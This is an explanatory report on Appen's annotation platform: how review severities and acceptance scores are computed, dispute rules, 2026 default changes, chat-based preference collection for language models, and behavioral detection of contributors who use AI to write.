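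With Appen's example threshold of 0.5, a unit marked "Minor Corrections" passes and one marked "Major Corrections" fails. Severities can also add up, so a unit with two classes of severity 0.3 each would fail, though it would pass with only one of them. A reviewer may fix a unit and still reject it, which gives it the status "Modified | Rejected".

If the customer has turned on rework, a rejected unit goes back to the contributor who submitted it, at most twice. The contributor may not learn what was wrong, because reviewers can leave the feedback box empty and customers can hide error classes from contributors. According to Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2026) for February, the contributor's counter of submitted tasks also excludes rework, so a unit done three times counts once.

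A customer who does not let reviewers make corrections can instead return rejected units to the pool for someone else to redo. Appen states that the original contributor, the reviewer and the next contributor all get paid in this case. Its rules on pay for people removed over low accuracy are less clear.

Contributors can answer a reviewer in two ways. If the customer allows comments, the contributor acknowledges the feedback and adds a remark for the project manager, but the unit's status doesn't change. If the customer requires a response, the contributor must acknowledge or dispute the feedback before doing other work, and a dispute can change the result. An earlier version of Appen's guide to error classes described a dispute option where the current version describes comments.

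The project owner decides disputes. According to Appen's *Dashboards in Quality Flow Projects*, the owner sees the original work, the reviewer's changes or remarks and the contributor's reply, then chooses which version to keep. The decision doesn't change acceptance rates retroactively, so a contributor who wins a dispute doesn't regain the lost point. Appen says customers typically turn disputes on at the start of a project, as training, and may turn them off once people's work becomes stable. Reviewers can then continue to score contributors who are no longer able to dispute a verdict.

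### Two scores from the same review

Review produces two main scores. One uses the severities and the other counts untouched units:

$$\text{job quality}=1-\frac{\text{sum of all severities}}{\text{units reviewed}}$$

$$\text{acceptance}=\frac{\text{units accepted without changes}}{\text{total judgments}}\times100$$

Appen works through an example with four units whose severities are 0, 1, 0.2 and 0.7. The reviewer accepted one unit unchanged, modified two and rejected one. The table assumes that the modified units were those with severities of 0.2 and 0.7:

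| Severity | Reviewer's action | Counts toward quality | Counts toward acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepted unchanged | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Modified | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Modified | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | Rejected | 0 | 0 |
| **Score for four units** | | **2.1 / 4 = 52.5%** | **1 / 4 = 25%** |

The scores differ because a small correction lowers quality by 0.2 points and acceptance by a whole point. Quality can also be lower than acceptance. If reviewers tag every unit with a minor fault of 0.2 but change nothing, acceptance is 100% and quality is 80%.

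The quality score depends on the severities the customer chooses. Lowering the 0.7 in this example to 0.4 would raise job quality from 52.5% to 60% with no change in the work, so comparing scores across projects is risky unless they use the same classes. Acceptance avoids this problem, but it counts a corrected comma the same as a rewritten page. Appen's formula for acceptance divides by "total judgments", which is ambiguous but presumably means judgments that went to review. If it meant every judgment, perfect work would score only 10% on a job where reviewers saw 10% of the judgments.

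### What customers can see about each worker

The dashboards and downloadable reports bring these measures together for each contributor:

- trust score, quiz scores and answers to individual test questions
- agreement with other contributors
- quality and acceptance scores, with a breakdown of errors by type
- work rate in units per hour, and working hours, which the software bases on activity on job pages
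- any flag for submitting pages too quickly

For audio transcription, the software also calculates a word error rate by comparing the original text with the reviewer's corrected version. Another panel compares reviewers with each other, which can help the customer notice when a strict reviewer is lowering a good contributor's scores.

Customers can download Krippendorff's alpha for each radio-button or checkbox question, calculated across the whole job. Alpha compares how much contributors disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Appen calls values from 0.61 to 0.8 "substantial".

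### Tighter defaults in 2026

Before April 2026, a Quality Flow job kept running by default after its test questions ran out, and could go on collecting answers without that check. Appen reversed that default in April, according to its *Product Release Notes* (2026), and set the frequency in work mode to one test question per page. Customers can now also set the pass mark for the quiz anywhere from 0% to 100%, though a mark of 0% would make the quiz a practice round because nobody could fail.

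A minimum time per page followed in May. Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2026) for that month describe it as time contributors must spend on a page "before they can submit". Contributors can in fact submit early, and their answers stay in the dataset, but the software flags these contributors and gives them no more work on that job until an administrator removes the flag. Appen's set-up guide explains that they see a screen saying no work is available and do not learn that they broke a rule.

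The rule is a reasonable defense against people who click through pages without reading, but failing to tell workers they have been shut out is hard on those who are honest and fast. Someone like Alejandra, who is already used to finding no tasks, could wait days for a job without knowing that the software had closed it only to her, so she would have no reason to contact anyone.

Contributors on projects and jobs created since May 11, 2026 also use a new interface, which Appen says responds faster. Jobs created between January 1, 2025 and May 10, 2026 keep the previous version. In June, Appen added an option to hand out units in the order the customer uploaded them, which helps customers who send new data every day and want the older batches finished first (*Product Release Notes*, 2026).

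### Several judgments or a reviewer

A work job that collects several judgments per unit cannot be followed by a QA job, so customers must choose between repeated answers and the form of review that includes feedback and rework. An older version of Appen's guide, written when the limit was 20 judgments per unit, said that combining the two was "coming soon". The limit is now 200, and Appen still says "coming soon". Its release notes for April, May and June 2026 do not mention a change.

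For simple questions, repeated answers are usually better value than review. Suppose contributors are right 90% of the time on a two-choice question and make independent errors. Stopping at two matching answers gives 97.2% accuracy for an average of 2.18 judgments per unit. One judgment per unit with a 10% review sample gives only 91%, even if the reviewers correct every error they see. Reviewing every unit would take about two passes per unit, and would be more accurate than repeated answers if reviewers caught more than 72% of the errors. For transcripts and other long answers, customers have little choice but to use reviewers.

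The restriction matters most when contributors share a misunderstanding. Suppose many contributors to the airline job miss the sarcasm in the tweet "Great, another two-hour delay". The first two choose "positive", so the software records a match and stops, and the unit looks like one of the easiest in the dataset. A reviewer could catch the mistake and explain it to both contributors, but this job cannot have a following QA job. The customer could try sending the finished units to a leading QA job, where a reviewer might correct the label. But Appen does not offer the feedback loop there, so the two contributors would keep making the same mistake.

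## Tools for large language model data up to 2026: comparing, rewriting and checking responses

A language model first learns from huge amounts of existing text, and developers then need people to help turn it into a useful assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate. They also compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which predicts what people would choose and scores the language model's answers in further training. Other people try to provoke unsafe output, which developers call red teaming. Appen advertises all three services in *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*.

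It is hard to tell how much of this work Appen does. Appen claims in *AI Data Platform (ADAP)* that it has completed 100 million "LLM data elements" and 10 billion units of data overall, and that 80% of "leading LLM builders" trust it. It does not define an element or name the builders. If an element is roughly a unit, language model work makes up about 1% of the total. Appen also reports more than 50 million hours of human work, or about 18 seconds per unit, which suggests that most units were quick labels and few were long conversations.

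### Ranking 25 models in 2022

Appen and Figure Eight Federal were already using ADAP to compare language systems before ChatGPT came out. Barlew's January 2022 presentation to IARPA describes a ranking system that they developed for KAIROS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. It worked in a loop:

1. Software called the match maker chose the most informative comparison, based on each model's current score and how uncertain that score was.
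2. ADAP showed a rater one document and the conclusions that five models had drawn from it. The rater ranked the conclusions and gave each a score.
3. An update function adjusted the models' scores and uncertainties, and the match maker chose again.

In Barlew's example, about 25 models extracted facts from text, and contributors without special training rated the extractions five at a time for naturalness and plausibility. Uncertainty was low for every model after about 50 ratings each. That takes about 250 screens, fewer than the 300 needed to show every pair of models side by side once. Barlew's chart is evidence that the ranking settled quickly, but not that it was right, because the chart omitted the quality scores.

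### A conversation in AI Chat Feedback

Appen launched AI Chat Feedback on August 23, 2023 (Appen, 2023). Contributors use it to talk to live models and judge the answers as they arrive. That November, Appen added conversations with several models at once.

The customer first connects the models to ADAP by entering each one's web address and secret key, then uploads a table in which each row stands for one conversation to collect. A unit is therefore a whole conversation. With two models, it goes as follows, according to Appen's guide:

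1. The contributor reads any earlier turns that the customer has supplied. Some jobs also ask the contributor to write background information for the models.
2. The contributor writes a prompt, or sends one from the customer, such as "What should I pack?", without being able to edit it.
3. Both models answer, and the contributor answers the customer's questions about each response, for example whether it is factually correct.
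4. The contributor picks the response with which to continue. If the customer has turned on the "enhanced" setting, the contributor also says how much better it is.
5. If the customer allows it, the contributor can write a replacement, and the conversation continues from that text.
6. The contributor sends another prompt, and can submit the conversation after reaching the customer's minimum number of turns. The customer can also set a maximum.

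The model whose answer is not chosen in the first turn has to continue from the other model's answer in the second. Later comparisons therefore depend partly on earlier choices, so a customer who wants to know how each model handles a whole conversation on its own needs separate single-model jobs.

### From export to training data

The export contains the whole conversation, and different fields suit different kinds of training:

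| Field | What it holds | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The contributor's message | New prompts for training or testing |
| Completion and model ID | Each response and the model that wrote it | The two sides of a preference pair |
| Selection | True for the chosen response, false for the other | Preferences for a reward model |
| Confidence | How much better the choice was, such as "much-better" | Giving clear preferences more weight |
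| Feedback | Answers to the customer's questions about each response | Evaluation, or training a model to spot errors |
| Custom response | The contributor's replacement | Example answers |

"Confidence" here means the strength of one person's preference, not ADAP's trust-weighted confidence score.

A contributor who can't choose between responses can press a button marked "Responses are near identical", and the tool picks one at random to continue the conversation. The export format in Appen's guide has no field that marks such a pick. The guide's sample record, which is probably filler, contains two almost identical greetings, one marked "much-better". A customer who found such a record in real data could not tell from the selection field whether a person or the software had made the choice.

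The damage depends on how the customer uses the data. Suppose contributors press the button in a quarter of turns, and prefer model A in 80% of the others. The expected share of recorded wins for A is

$$0.75\times0.80+0.25\times0.50=0.725$$

Random picks still rank the models correctly, because they amount to giving each model half a win for a tie. A reward model is affected more, since a quarter of its training pairs would train it to prefer one of two equivalent answers for no reason. The errors should roughly cancel out over many pairs, but they add noise that the customer cannot filter out.

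Other preference projects avoid this problem. *TaP* (2025), which generated preference data with language models and checked it against people's choices, gave its human annotators a "Tie" option. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discarded pairs when an annotator could not decide. An Appen customer could get a similar result by also asking contributors whether two responses are nearly the same, and dropping the pairs where they say yes.

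### Showing two models out of three

Reading long answers from many models takes time. In March 2024, Appen added a setting that shows contributors answers from only some of the models, chosen at random for each turn. With three models and two shown, there are three possible pairs, so 900 turns give about 300 comparisons per pair. Showing all three would give two comparisons per turn, because the winner beats both others, but contributors would have to read and assess three answers per turn instead of two.

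The number of pairs rises quickly with the number of models. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for two evenly matched models, assuming that every turn is independent:

| Models | Pairs | Comparisons per pair in 900 turns | Margin of error for a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 300 | ±6 points |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | ±10 points |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | ±22 points |

The real margins are wider, since a contributor's turns within one conversation are not independent. With ten models, the 2022 match maker would be better, because random draws keep using turns on pairs whose winner is already clear.

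### Templates and models inside the job

In March 2024, Appen introduced "My LLM Journey", a menu of project templates that customers can use instead of designing these jobs from scratch. Choosing a template creates a Quality Flow project, with sample data if the customer wants it. Appen's *My LLM Journey Overview* lists templates for extracting question-answer pairs from documents, writing prompts, comparing live or pre-generated conversations, and correcting a model's answers. For red teaming, contributors use AI Chat Feedback to test the limits of the customer's model and assess its answers using the customer's own questions.

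Another 19 templates are for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Nine help contributors divide documents into coherent passages and improve them, and seven are for evaluating, ranking and correcting the model's answers. The split makes sense because a bad answer can result from the software finding the wrong passage or from the model misusing a relevant one.

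Model Mate, which Appen released in May 2024, also lets customers put a model inside a labeling job. The job can send the model the customer's data, a contributor's answer or an uploaded image when the page loads or when the contributor clicks a button. The model might translate a text, warn of toxic content, suggest improvements to an answer or write a first draft in an editable box. Appen turns these requests off by default in QA and rework jobs. Customers can also leave the model's responses out of the results, but then they can't check later how much of a contributor's text came from the model.

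Annotate With AI, which Appen released in February 2024, pre-fills answers to multiple-choice questions. The contributor accepts or changes the model's answer, and the customer decides whether to display the label "Pre-annotated with AI". The export includes both the model's answer and the contributor's. In the example in Appen's guide, the two answers match but are wrong, because the model gives St. Petersburg as the capital of Russia and the contributor accepts it.

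Contributors may accept most suggestions because the model is good or because they are not paying attention, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy. A better check is to give some of the same units to people who see no suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used such a control group in its experiment on labels from GPT-4 and Llama. It also compared suggestions identified as AI-generated with suggestions that were not, and Appen lets customers choose between the two.

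### Answers that contributors did not write

Contributors can also use models without permission. If a customer pays for human writing but receives a chatbot's text, a model trained on that text may learn the chatbot's mistakes and habits. Some customers do allow some use of models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* let annotators consult GPT-4o, Claude and other models while checking answers.

The rate of such use varies widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific, which is popular with academic researchers, and on Mechanical Turk. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for using language models. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Both samples were small and neither came from Appen, so the rate on CrowdGen could be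 near either figure or between them.

One of the two defenses Appen offers customers is a paste block, which, according to Appen, stops contributors from pasting by right click or keyboard shortcut. Contributors can still type in an answer they read on a phone.

Appen's AI Detector, released in December 2024, analyzes people's behavior as they write, whereas most detectors analyze the finished text. In *Deciphering AI from Human Generated Text* (2023), Appen data scientists Arjun Patel and Phoebe Liu tested this idea by having crowd workers write with no help, with a search engine or with AI. The median proportion of keypresses was 0.918 for unaided writing and 0.374 with AI. People using AI also deleted less and moved the mouse out of the window more often.

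AI Detector marks a text when it estimates at least a 92% chance that AI wrote it. After three such texts from one contributor, it flags the contributor, and a project manager decides what to do, according to Appen's *AI Detector* (2025). Appen's guide gives 99.9% certainty that at least one of the three is AI-generated, while the 2025 article gives 99%. The higher figure follows if the errors are independent:

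$$1-(1-0.92)^3\approx0.9995$$

By the same reasoning, the chance that all three are AI-generated is only about 78% (0.92³). This calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful, because a contributor who drafts their own text in a word processor and pastes it in will look suspicious every time.

The limit of three marks also stays the same however many texts a contributor writes. If the software wrongly marked just 1% of honest texts at random, about 0.1% of honest contributors would reach the limit after 20 texts, but 8% would after 100. Appen doesn't give this error rate for the released detector. In Appen's tests, an earlier behavioral model wrongly marked 11% of human texts, though the released version may be stricter.

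Appen chose this approach because text-based detectors had done badly on its own data. For Appen's *Navigating the AI Detection Landscape* (2024), 24 contributors in the United States and the Philippines produced 636 texts on ADAP, 302 of them without AI. The outside detectors wrongly flagged between 16.67% and 70% of the human texts.

These results are now out of date. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found near-zero false positive rates for general-purpose language models used as detectors. One of them, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

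Partly AI-written text is still difficult to classify. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles and counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, of which Pangram labeled 108 as AI and GPTZero labeled them as human. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors rarely labeled human writing "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. The same difficulty applies to answers that contributors write and then have a chatbot polish. None of these four studies used texts from Appen's contributors.

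Customers can't use Appen's AI Detector and its paste block together, because AI Detector requires pasting to be enabled. AI Detector also works only in jobs with a single text box, and Appen advises against using it for texts under 150 words. This rules it out for AI Chat Feedback, where only the paste block is available.

### Checking a conversation

Chat jobs also lack test questions, the platform's oldest check. According to Appen's guide, test questions in Quality Flow support text fields, radio buttons and checkboxes, but the guide doesn't list the chat tool. In May 2026, Appen extended support for test questions without known answers, but announced nothing for chat. A customer could still set a separate quiz in which people use radio buttons to judge pre-written pairs of responses, and invite only those who pass to the chat job. This would test their judgment before they start, but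 not how carefully they work during the job.

Repeated judgments don't help much either, because contributors who start with the same prompt may get different answers from the live models. Their conversations then diverge, so there is no common set of answers to vote on. Quality in chat jobs therefore depends on recruiting good contributors and on the reviewers in QA jobs.

A reviewer can go back through each turn and answer the same questions about each response. By default, the reviewer sees the first contributor's choices, but customers can hide them to get an independent opinion. A different preference does not prove that the first contributor made a mistake. In *TaP*, human annotators who judged the same pairs of responses agreed only about 80% of the time.

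Customers can also let reviewers edit a contributor's replacement answers and send new messages to the model. Appen recommends only slight corrections to style, spelling or grammar, because larger changes may disrupt the model's next responses. A reviewer who finds a serious factual error in an early replacement may therefore have to reject the whole conversation.
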